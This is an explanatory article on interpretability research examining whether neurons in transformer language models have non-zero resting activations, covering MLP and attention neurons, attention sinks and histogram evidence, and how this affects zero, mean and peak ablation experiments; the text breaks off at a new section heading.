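# Do neurons in transformers have a non-zero resting activation, and what does it mean for ablation experiments?

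## What is a resting activation, and what is claimed about it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. As it processes text, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, many of which researchers call neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron's resting activation (also called its baseline or default activation) is its value when the input contains nothing it responds to. If a neuron responds to French text, for example, its resting activation is its value on an input such as an English recipe.

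Resting activations matter mostly for ablation experiments, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and sees what the model can no longer do. The most common replacement is zero. This seems harmless for a neuron that rests at zero, but if a neuron rests at 3, setting it to zero removes its information and also feeds the later layers a value that may never have occurred in training. The model is then off-distribution, meaning in an internal state unlike any it produces on ordinary inputs, and some of the damage comes from that state rather than from the missing information.

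In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed that neurons have a default activation that is usually, but not always, zero.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of this process. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

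Two kinds of layer alternate. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each token position separately, and in its simple form computes

MLP(z) = W_out σ(W_in z + b_in) + b_out

Here z is the residual stream after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and b_in and b_out are learned constants called biases. The activation function σ is applied to each coordinate separately. For each MLP neuron, σ takes a number called the pre-activation and outputs the neuron's activation. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU is a similar but smoother function.

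Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head first computes a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, at every position j. For each position i, it then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the attention weights A_ij are positive and add up to one. Finally, it multiplies r_i by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream. The vector r_i often has 64 or 128 coordinates, and each coordinate is an attention pre-output neuron (sometimes called a "z activation").

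Not everyone would call these coordinates neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reserves the word for values that come out of an element-wise activation function, which makes sense because such a function acts on individual coordinates and so encourages the model to align its features with them. There is no such function between W_V and W_O, so one could rotate the coordinates of r_i, undo the rotation inside W_O, and have exactly the same model. The rotation would spread one coordinate's non-zero resting value over many others, so the resting value of a single attention neuron depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. The resting vector of the whole head is safer to use, since rotation doesn't change its length. Pochinkov and colleagues nevertheless use "neuron" in the wider sense, and they study only attention coordinates.

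A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a linear feature by a direction in the residual stream and notes that a feature may lie close to a single neuron but is often spread over many coordinates. A feature can therefore change the activations of many neurons, each of which may also respond to other features.

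### Ablation and activation patching

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the aim of ablation as measuring how much a component matters: run the model with the component intact, run it again with the component disabled, and compare performance. The trouble lies in "disabled", since the later layers need some number as input. There are five main choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
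- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen dataset.
- Peak ablation sets it to its most common value, the mode, over a chosen dataset. Pochinkov and colleagues, who introduced it, sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest one.
- Resample ablation uses the value that the activation took on another, randomly drawn input.
- Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposal, uses the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. No formula yields this constant, so they generally start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, as does *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

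Papers don't always use these names in the same way. Pochinkov and colleagues, for example, do "resampling" by feeding their text models random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, all of which are much stranger inputs than another ordinary document.

Activation patching is a more targeted relative of ablation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a chosen respect, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the example of a sentence in which Bilbo and Frodo are talking and Bilbo then gives a sword to someone. The correct next word is "Frodo". In the contrasting prompt the two names trade roles, so the correct word changes while the sentence keeps its shape. If patching one head moves the model towards the other name, the head carries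 information about who is who. Ablation measures what the model loses without a component, whereas patching tests whether the component carries one particular difference. (Li and Janson use "activation patching" more loosely, for any replacement of an activation.)

Researchers have recently questioned whether zero is a neutral replacement for a component's activation. Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be a baseline state, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the broader claim that a transformer "has no null value for a component's output". Pochinkov and colleagues are more hopeful that a neutral value exists, at least for single neurons.

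### The hypothesis

Pochinkov and colleagues started from histograms of attention pre-output activations. On the strength of these they suggested that every neuron has a default value, or baseline, which it takes whenever nothing in the input is relevant to it, and that this value is "typically at zero". The neuron leaves this value as it fires in proportion to the features that it is tuned to pick up. They put this in words only, but it translates easily into a formula:

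a(x) = a₀ + Σᵢ kᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, and the constant a₀ is its resting activation. Each fᵢ(x) is the strength of one feature in the input, and is zero when the feature is absent. The coefficient kᵢ is the neuron's sensitivity to that feature, and may be negative. The sum runs over the features the neuron is tuned to, so when none of them is present, the sum is zero and a(x) = a₀.

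The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w, its column of the output matrix, to the residual stream. By the formula, this contribution is the sum of a₀w, which is the same for every input, and a remainder that varies with the features. Setting the neuron to a₀ removes only the remainder, while setting it to zero also removes a₀w. Removing a₀w shifts the residual stream by the same amount on every input, even those with no relevant feature. If a₀ is zero, the two interventions are identical.

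Pochinkov and colleagues therefore expect ablation to do harm in two ways. It removes information, and this loss should be the same whichever constant replaces the activation. It also adds "noise" by pushing the model off-distribution, and this should grow with the distance between the constant and the default value. Some constant should then do the least harm, and in their tests the mode had a small advantage in most settings. They suggest that even a small push might matter because the residual stream typically grows exponentially from layer to layer, which could amplify the noise. I don't think growth alone implies this, because layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer, so a disturbance that didn't grow along with the stream would become less important.

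The claim is modest in scope. The paper calls it a "simplistic working model" and examines attention neurons in four models. It reports that most of those neurons centre on zero, with only a minority of exceptions. How large that minority is, and how much it contributes to what a model does, are open questions.

The idea grew out of an earlier project by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), *Dissecting Language Models*, which aimed to remove a skill such as coding from a model by deleting the neurons that support it. They noticed that activations cluster around zero in MLP neurons and in most attention neurons. So they assumed that a neuron is at zero for most inputs, "providing the default 'null' information", and departs from zero when it conveys something specific. Three of their four measures of a neuron's importance rely on that assumption (how often the activation is positive, its average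 absolute size, and its root mean square). The fourth, standard deviation, doesn't depend on where the neuron rests. They then scored each neuron by dividing its importance on the skill to be forgotten by its importance on everything else, and set the high-scoring neurons to zero.

This scheme can hide the specialization of a neuron that doesn't rest at zero. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.3 above its resting value on code and 0.03 above it on other text. If it rests at zero, the ratio of average absolute activation on code to that on other text is 10, and the neuron is clearly a coding neuron. If it rests at 3, the ratio is 3.3 to 3.03, or about 1.09, and the neuron looks like a generalist. The later paper kept the idea of a default but dropped the assumption that it must be zero.

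### Mode, mean, resting value, least harmful constant

People discussing a neuron's "baseline" can switch between four different quantities: its most common value, its average value, its value when no relevant feature is present, and the constant that harms the model least when it replaces the neuron's activation. Only the third is the resting activation as defined above.

For example, a neuron with a₀ = 0.5 that responds to a single feature, French text, with k = 2 has an activation of 0.5 on other text and 2.5 on French. The table gives the four quantities for two datasets.

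| Quantity | 10% French | 60% French |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no relevant feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mode | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Least harmful constant | depends on later layers | depends on later layers |

The neuron and its resting value are the same in both columns, but the mode and mean change with the dataset. The mode approximates the resting value well only when the relevant features are rare, so in the French-heavy dataset, peak ablation would set the neuron to the value that indicates "French".

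The least harmful constant depends on what the later layers do with the neuron and on how the damage is scored. In one case that Li and Janson work out, the output depends linearly on the activation (with coefficients independent of it), and the score is the squared change in the output. The best constant is then the mean, which is 0.7 in the left column. Harm in this case grows with distance from the mean, contrary to the expectation that it grows with distance from the default value, and the resting value of 0.5 does slightly worse than 0.7. Real transformers are far from linear, as Li and Janson stress, and there the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resting value is a better one.

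For many neurons, these distinctions hardly matter. When the distribution of activations is symmetric with one peak, the mode and the mean are equal. The resting value is also equal to them if features push the neuron up and down equally, and so is the least harmful constant if errors in either direction do equal harm in later layers. Pochinkov and colleagues describe most attention neurons as roughly symmetric about zero, which would explain why zero and mean ablation work as well as they do.

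The four differ when the distribution is lopsided, as in the French example, or has more than one peak. A neuron that spends half its time near −1 and half near 1 has a mean of zero, a value it almost never takes. Pochinkov and colleagues show a two-peaked neuron in RoBERTa, a text model, with neither peak at zero. We cannot tell from the histogram alone which peak is the resting value, because that depends on which features the neuron responds to, and there is no complete list of those for any neuron in a large model. Similarly, if a feature is present in every input, its contribution never varies, so no measurement on ordinary text can separate it from a₀.

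### The biological analogy

The terms "resting" and "firing" come from neuroscience, which distinguishes a nerve cell's resting membrane potential from spontaneous firing. The resting membrane potential is the voltage across the membrane of a cell that is not signalling, typically around −70 millivolts. It is internal to the cell, and a cell at this voltage sends no spikes to its neighbours. In spontaneous firing, cells emit spikes at some baseline rate without a stimulus, and other cells receive those spikes. A non-zero resting activation resembles spontaneous firing because later layers receive it on every input. The membrane potential is closer to a pre-activation that the activation function turns into zero. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also draws on spontaneous firing, with the aim of improving models that run faster because small activations are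 set to zero. It adds to each treated layer a learned vector that does not depend on the input, so the vector's constant effect can be folded into a bias after training. With half the activations of Llama 3 8B set to zero, this addition lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 8.34 to 7.83, compared with 6.75 for the untouched model. A constant term can therefore repair part of the damage caused by zeroing, but because Xu and colleagues added the term themselves, their result does not show whether ordinary training gives neurons a non-zero resting value.

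## What in a transformer could give a neuron a non-zero resting value?

MLP neurons and attention pre-output neurons compute their values differently, so a constant offset has different sources in each. In an MLP neuron, it comes from the bias, the average residual stream and the activation function. In an attention pre-output neuron, it comes mainly from the token the head attends to when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Neither computation guarantees a resting value of zero, although training often favors a value close to it.

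### The pre-activation of an MLP neuron at rest

The pre-activation of an MLP neuron is p = w · z + b, where w is the neuron's row of W_in, z is the normalised residual stream and b is the neuron's bias. Let z̄ be the average of z over inputs that contain none of the neuron's features. The average pre-activation on those inputs is w · z̄ + b. Individual inputs give values above and below this average, because z always contains other features and w is rarely exactly orthogonal to all of them. A neuron therefore has a range of resting values, and a₀ is best read as the middle of that range.

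A neuron without a bias can still have a non-zero resting pre-activation. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives an MLP formula for recent Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that has no bias term, but w · z̄ can still take any value. Similarly, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that very small networks with the bias removed from a hidden layer learned a substitute by averaging over many features, if they were given enough of them.

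Non-zero resting values may even be more useful in bias-free models. An MLP with an output bias b_out can add any constant vector to the residual stream directly, but without that bias the constant has to come from the neurons, as the sum of their a₀w terms. This is a reason to expect non-zero resting values, not evidence that they exist, since a model may not need the constant.

The resting value can also depend on position. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at the first token and at the first full stop or line break (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). These are residual-stream coordinates with a huge and nearly constant value. After the normalisation that precedes attention, the vector at such a token is close to zero everywhere except in two coordinates. If the normalisation before the MLP has the same effect, as it should, a neuron's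 pre-activation there depends almost entirely on its weights for those two coordinates and barely changes with the text. The neuron would then have one resting value at these few tokens and another everywhere else.

### From pre-activation to activation

GELU and SiLU, the two smooth functions that have largely replaced ReLU, do not turn negative pre-activations into exactly zero as ReLU does. GELU multiplies the pre-activation p by Φ(p), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below p. SiLU computes p / (1 + e^(−p)).

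| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | about 0 | −0.015 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |

GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near p = −0.75, and SiLU its minimum of about −0.28 near p = −1.28. An ungated GELU or SiLU neuron with a negative resting pre-activation therefore rests between its function's minimum and zero. At p = −3, a GELU neuron's output is almost zero, while a SiLU neuron's is still about half its minimum. If the resting pre-activation is positive, the resting value is non-zero under all three functions, including ReLU.

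An offset of −0.1 is small for one neuron, but such offsets can add up across a layer. If 10,000 neurons all rest at −0.1 and their output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, their constant contributions add up to a vector of length about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. That is as large as the contribution of a single neuron with an activation of 10.

Kong and colleagues point out that in much interpretability work, a neuron counts as active only when its pre-activation is positive, a convention left over from ReLU models. In GELU and SiLU models, negative pre-activations still affect the output, and Kong and colleagues find that some neurons carry grammatical information in the negative range.

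### Gated neurons

The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in that study use a gated MLP, in which each neuron is the product of two projections of the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g) · u, with g = w_gate · z and u = w_up · z

The activation is zero when either factor is zero, and it can take either sign because u can. Multiplying by u also removes the floor of −0.28. With g = −1, the activation is −0.54 when u = 2 and +0.54 when u = −2. A strongly negative gate still brings the activation close to zero, for example −0.03 when g = −6 and u = 2.

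In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u. It is strongly positive when the residual stream points along w_gate + w_up and strongly negative when it points along w_gate − w_up. Zero therefore lies between the two features, whereas for a ReLU neuron it is the minimum activation.

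There is some reason to expect the average to be near zero too. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that w_gate and w_up are roughly perpendicular. If the residual stream were spread evenly in all directions around zero, every input would have a mirror image with the same g and the opposite u, and the two activations would cancel. Real residual streams are less even. When u has a non-zero average and the gate doesn't fully close, the neuron has a non-zero average activation.

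### Superposition and negative biases

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, many absent features also appear to be weakly present. Elhage and colleagues studied how a network handles this interference, using a toy model that compresses a list of n feature strengths, x, into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wx, and tries to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise lies between 0 and 1.

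Suppose the directions of two features have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2. When only the first is present, at full strength, the readout for the second is 0.2 when it should be 0. A bias of −0.2 brings this to zero, and ReLU removes anything that falls below zero. The bias also lowers the readout for the second feature from 1 to 0.8 when that feature is present at full strength. This trade-off is worthwhile if features are rare, because without the bias, false readings of the second feature would be far more common than the feature itself. A linear model can't filter out interference this way, and it never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

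When an input to the toy model contains no features, each output is ReLU(b_i) and the loss is the sum of the squares of these outputs, so only positive biases add to it. With 20 features and S = 0.99, about 82% of inputs are empty, so training strongly pushes the outputs to rest at exactly zero. The exceptions are features that the network has no room to represent. The best output for each of these is a constant equal to the feature's average strength, so its bias is positive.

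The units in this argument are outputs of the toy model, but like MLP neurons, each reads one direction from a vector that holds many features and then applies ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues instead put the ReLU on the hidden layer and allowed that layer a bias, they found the opposite: training made all the hidden biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU is linear. They regard this as a weakness of the set-up, since a network that only has to reproduce its input gains nothing from a non-linear hidden layer. Still, the result suggests that the sign of the bias depends on what the neuron does. A neuron that detects a rare feature benefits from a negative bias, while one that mostly passes a signal along could well rest above zero.

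Later work has somewhat weakened the case for negative biases. The toy features occur independently, but real ones are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that much of the interference reinforces the signal, and a negative bias has to suppress only the harmful remainder. This suppression produces an exact zero only with ReLU. If a negative bias holds a SiLU neuron's pre-activation at −1, the neuron rests at −0.269, near its minimum.

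### Attention neurons and the attention sink

The softmax function makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must always attend to something. Even when no token is relevant, the weight is still spread over the available tokens, and the neuron's resting value is the weighted average of the values at those tokens.

In some models, including GPT-2, part of this average is constant because the model adds a learned bias b_V to every value vector. The attention weights sum to one, so Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V) equals Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + b_V, and the full bias reaches the neuron on every input, wherever the head attends.

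In most large language models, the spare weight goes to an attention sink, a token that receives most of a head's attention when nothing else is relevant. The sink is usually the first token. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position receives no information from later ones, so if every text starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, the value vector there is always the same. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that even without this special token, models turn the first position into a sink within two layers, and the representation there loses the word's meaning.

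Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has 0.3 in some coordinate, and the other tokens average 0 in that coordinate. The neuron's activation is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.285. The 95% is realistic. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) used a short test prompt to track one layer of the language model OLMo-7B over the course of training. The share of attention on sink tokens, averaged over heads, settled between 90% and 100%.

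More generally, if A₀ is the weight on the sink, v₀ the sink's coordinate and m the weighted average over the other tokens, the activation is A₀v₀ + (1 − A₀)m. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets v₀ to about zero, which leaves (1 − A₀)m, and describes 1 − A₀ as an implicit gate on the head. If v₀ is not zero, the offset A₀v₀ shrinks as the head becomes active. If the sink's share in the example falls to 20% and the relevant tokens average 2, the activation is 0.06 + 1.6 = 1.66, and the offset has fallen from 0.285 to 0.06. The formula a₀ + Σᵢ kᵢfᵢ(x) fits such a neuron only approximately, because it always includes the full resting value.

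### How large is the sink's value vector?

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's neurons rest close to zero too. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that the vector should be close to zero when a head needs to leave the residual stream unchanged. If all of the head's attention is on the sink, its output is the sink's value vector, so the output is zero only if that vector is zero. In the paper's experiment, a single head trained to produce nothing for flagged tokens and to reproduce its input for the others developed a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero.

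Measurements on large models mostly agree. Guo and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the first token has a much smaller value vector, on average over layers and heads, than other tokens, a pattern they call a value-state drain. A 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, lists similar findings for BERT and for vision transformers. However, Guo and colleagues measured the vectors after multiplication by the output matrix, which could shrink a vector even if the pre-output neurons are far from zero. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) helps to resolve this ambiguity by attributing the drain to the value matrix W_V, which maps the sink's fixed representation to a near-zero vector, so the pre-output neurons are already close to zero.

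An experiment on a single head supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text, where they call it dormant, and to other tokens on computer code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia. If the head had been supplying a large constant that later layers relied on while dormant, removing it should have made predictions worse on Wikipedia too.

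"Close to zero" still leaves room for a non-zero constant, and theory gives a reason why one might remain. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, in which the head adds its output directly to the scores for the next token. With attention to the sink held fixed at a high level, training drives the sink's value vector towards one with the same number in every coordinate. Training doesn't remove that number because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a non-zero constant does no more harm than zero. By their estimate, the vector shrinks to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial length and stays there. It also acquires a small correction that cancels the contribution from the other tokens.

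Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs, and they describe it as an implicit bias term learned in training. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the same shared term in models that handle several media. It reports that turning head outputs towards the sink's value vector, without changing their length, improved performance, which suggests that the vector is more than a meaningless residue.

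The two accounts can be reconciled because the drain makes the sink's value vector small only relative to the others. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.2, the others have length 2, and the sink receives 95% of the attention. The sink then contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The others together contribute at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, by the triangle inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses to explain why attention to small vectors has so little effect. A vector ten times shorter than its neighbours can therefore provide most of the head's output at rest, though that output is small compared with an active head's.

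Some sinks have large value vectors, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from sinks with small value vectors. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore uses value vectors and head outputs, as well as attention weights, to decide whether a head is inactive. Neurons in a head with a large sink vector are good candidates for the minority that Pochinkov and colleagues found do not centre on zero.

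### Learned sinks and gates

Some newer designs give a head an explicit way to do nothing. Sun and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 an extra key k′ and value v′, learned parameters that belong to no token. When a dormant head attends to this slot, its neurons rest near v′, which one can read from the weights without running the model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model with the slot. In GPT-2, the slot received much of the attention. In the Llama-type model, it did so only in layers 3 to 6, and then attention returned to the beginning-of-sequence token. The resting values in that model's later layers therefore depend on an ordinary token's value vector again.

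Softmax-1 fixes the resting value at zero. It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which is equivalent to adding an extra slot with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than one. With ten tokens that all score −5, they add up to 0.063, so the head outputs about 6% of the average value vector. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, this change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. In their toy task, Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU so that weights could be exactly zero, and neither sinks nor value-state drains appeared.

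A gate can also silence a head without an attention sink. The survey describes Value-State Gated Attention, in which a learned gate, computed from the value vectors, controls how much of a head's output gets through. The resting activation of such a head could be defined either before or after the gate. When the gate is closed, the activation after it is near zero, but the weighted average before it can have any value because nothing downstream receives it.

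## Where do neuron activations sit in real models?

In published measurements, most neurons' activations cluster around zero, but a minority's do not. None of the studies below reports how large that minority is. Most plot only a few neurons or pool a whole layer into one curve, so there is less evidence about individual neurons than the studies' general agreement suggests.

### Attention neurons

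Pochinkov and Schoots plotted the activations of 100 attention pre-output neurons from layer 2 of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They made separate histograms for the Pile (a large collection of general text), the Pile without its GitHub portion, and computer code. Most neurons had a large, sharp spike at zero, often with a heavy tail or a second peak. They concluded that 0.0 is a good model of the default activation for "most (but not all)" of them. OPT-125M has 12 layers with 768 attention neurons each, so these plots cover about 1% of its attention neurons. The 100 neurons also belong to only two heads, which makes the sample less varied than its size suggests. Neurons in the same head share their attention weights, so if a head's attention sink has a large value vector, many of its neurons will be shifted away from zero together.

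The histograms in the later paper by Pochinkov and colleagues come from RoBERTa Large, a 2019 model. One plot averages the distributions of all the neurons in a layer, and two others show single neurons with unusual distributions, including the one with two peaks. The paper describes most neurons' activations as roughly Gaussian or double-exponential around zero. A double-exponential (Laplace) distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

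Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) studied how to speed up inference by skipping small activations. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, they sampled activations from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of a more recent model, Llama 3 8B, on C4, a dataset of web text. The inputs to the attention and MLP layers looked Gaussian. The intermediate values inside those layers (the attention pre-output neurons and the gated MLP neurons) looked more like a Laplace distribution. All of the distributions had a mean of zero and a single peak.

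These curves reveal little about individual neurons because each curve pools thousands. The sign of an attention neuron is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of its row in W_V and its column in W_O gives the same model. Training starts from random weights that favour neither sign, so a neuron that rests at 0.2 could just as easily have rested at −0.2. A pooled curve will therefore centre on zero wherever the individual neurons rest. For example, if half the neurons rest at 0.2, half rest at −0.2, and each varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooled curve has a single peak at zero, where no neuron rests.

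### MLP neurons

The fullest statistics on MLP neurons come from three small models that use GELU. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports the mean, skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of every neuron's pre-activation in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160m, computed over 100 million tokens of the Pile. The study's aim was to find universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting weights. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met the study's threshold for universality.

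Universal neurons typically have a large negative bias, and their pre-activations have a large negative mean with high skewness and kurtosis. The pre-activation is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect if the neuron detects a rare feature and uses its bias to suppress interference. After GELU, such a neuron rests close to zero.

The other neurons, about 99% of that model, usually have pre-activations with a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. They have no obvious off state. If the pre-activation of such a neuron averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, its activation is between −0.17 and 0 on 84% of tokens. It is hard to tell whether −1 is realistic, because Gurnee and colleagues mainly compare the averages as percentiles within each layer. These percentiles show that universal neurons have lower averages than other neurons in their layer,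 but not how far below zero a typical neuron's average is.

The case for a resting activation of zero is stronger for the gated neurons in newer models. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B have a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails on both sides. Their example is neuron 4865 in layer 22, where a mixture of Laplace distributions fits the activations better than a Gaussian does. Its large activations nearly all occur when the gate is open, and positive and negative ones are about equally common. The model has roughly 348,000 such neurons, so a single histogram is only an illustration.

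*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of positive values in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B, measured on 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. The gate factor, SiLU(g), is positive 25% of the time in Llama and 29% in SmolLM3, so it usually lies between −0.28 and 0. The full activation, SiLU(g) · u, is positive 50% of the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points.

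A roughly even split is expected because the sign of a gated neuron is also arbitrary (reversing both w_up and the neuron's output vector leaves the layer's output unchanged). But the split is more even than it would be if many neurons favoured one sign. If each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer kept one fixed sign, with positive and negative equally likely, the share of positive values would typically differ from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points. In 21 of Llama's 32 layers the share rounds to 50.0%, and in the other 11 it is off by 0.1 points, which suggests a typical difference of about 0.05 points.

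Misses that small imply that few gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can rest far from zero relative to how much they vary, although the study draws no conclusion about resting values. Either a typical neuron is positive on between 44% and 56% of tokens, or about 1.5% of neurons have a fixed sign and all the others are perfectly balanced. This is the closest these studies come to counting the exceptions, and it applies only to gated MLP neurons. None of these studies gives the share of positive values for attention neurons, which the hypothesis was about.

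A plot by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they set activations smaller than a threshold to zero, the share of neurons that stay above the threshold on every token falls exponentially as the text gets longer. If many neurons rested far from zero, they would stay above the threshold throughout, and the curve would level off. However, the plot also counts coordinates of the residual stream as neurons, and a neuron with a small offset would drop below the threshold like any other.

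Three other papers provide less evidence about resting activations. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a default of 0.0 for most neurons in a text-and-image model, again based on example plots. Kong and colleagues examined neurons in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and in three newer models, but they shifted each neuron's values to a mean of zero before analysing their distribution, which removes any offset. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives skewness and kurtosis for neurons in a Llama model, but neither measure depends on the distribution's mean.

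### Estimating the peak

A neuron's most common value is harder to find than its mean, because it can depend on the width of the bins. Pochinkov and colleagues don't state the width they used.

If the bins are too narrow, which one is fullest depends on chance. Suppose a neuron's activations are Gaussian and are measured on 100,000 tokens, the number Pochinkov and colleagues used to evaluate their text models. With bins 0.01 standard deviations wide, each bin near the peak contains about 400 activations, and that count varies by chance by about 20, or 5%. A Gaussian curve falls by only 5% within 0.3 standard deviations of its peak, so the fullest bin could easily be that far from the true peak. The peak of a Laplace-shaped neuron is much easier to locate, because the curve falls by 5% within 0.04 standard deviations.

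Wide bins can hide a narrow peak. Suppose a neuron's activation is within about 0.01 of zero on 10% of tokens, and on the other 90% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The fullest bin is at zero if the bins are 0.01 wide, but near 1 if they are 0.5 wide. Both answers are valid, but they lead to very different replacement values.

A fixed bin width also can't suit every layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the cut-off for a layer's largest activations grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3. Scaling the bins to each neuron avoids this problem. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does so with 400 bins that span three standard deviations on either side of the mean, although it uses them to compare languages rather than to find a peak.

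GELU and SiLU can themselves create a peak in the distribution of a neuron's activations. All pre-activations between about −0.98 and −0.55 give a GELU output within 0.01 of the minimum of −0.17, so if a neuron's pre-activation is often in this range, its activation histogram can peak near −0.17 even if its average pre-activation is outside the range. For ungated MLP neurons, it is safer to find the peak of the pre-activation distribution and apply the activation function to that value.

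The first token can also determine where the estimated peak falls. In a left-to-right model whose texts all start with the same special token, a neuron's activations at that position are identical and fall into one bin. In texts of 128 tokens, the first position accounts for 0.8% of the data, while the fullest bin of the Gaussian neuron above holds only 0.4%, so the estimated peak would be the neuron's value on the first token. Researchers differ in how they handle this token. Shabalin and Piotrowski discard the first two positions when they test their simplified models. Liu and colleagues leave the initial tokens of a text untouched when they set activations to zero, because most of the damage comes from those tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues do not mention excluding the first token.

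### What a histogram cannot establish

A neuron's peak is its most common activation on one dataset, so even a perfect estimate of the peak can give the neuron's active value instead of its resting value, as in the earlier French example. The Pile is around 10% computer code according to Pochinkov and Schoots, so a neuron that detects code would peak at its resting value there, but it would peak at its active value on a corpus that is 70% code. Comparing a neuron's peaks across several datasets would reveal this problem. Pochinkov and Schoots have plots that allow this comparison for their 100 neurons, with and without code, but they do not report which peaks move.

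A sharp peak at zero does not prove that a neuron has an off state. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If both were independent Gaussians centred on zero, their product would have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, although neither number ever switches off. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that multiplying a random Gaussian vector by a random Gaussian matrix gives a Laplace-like distribution, but they add that this may not be the actual cause because real weights and activations are not independent. Still, the shape alone can't distinguish a neuron that is silent most of the time from one that is always slightly active.

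Gaussian histograms are even harder to interpret. The sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, so a neuron that responds weakly to hundreds of features will have a Gaussian histogram. Ordinary text may always contain some of those features, so the histogram's peak need not be at a₀.

### Measuring the value without the feature

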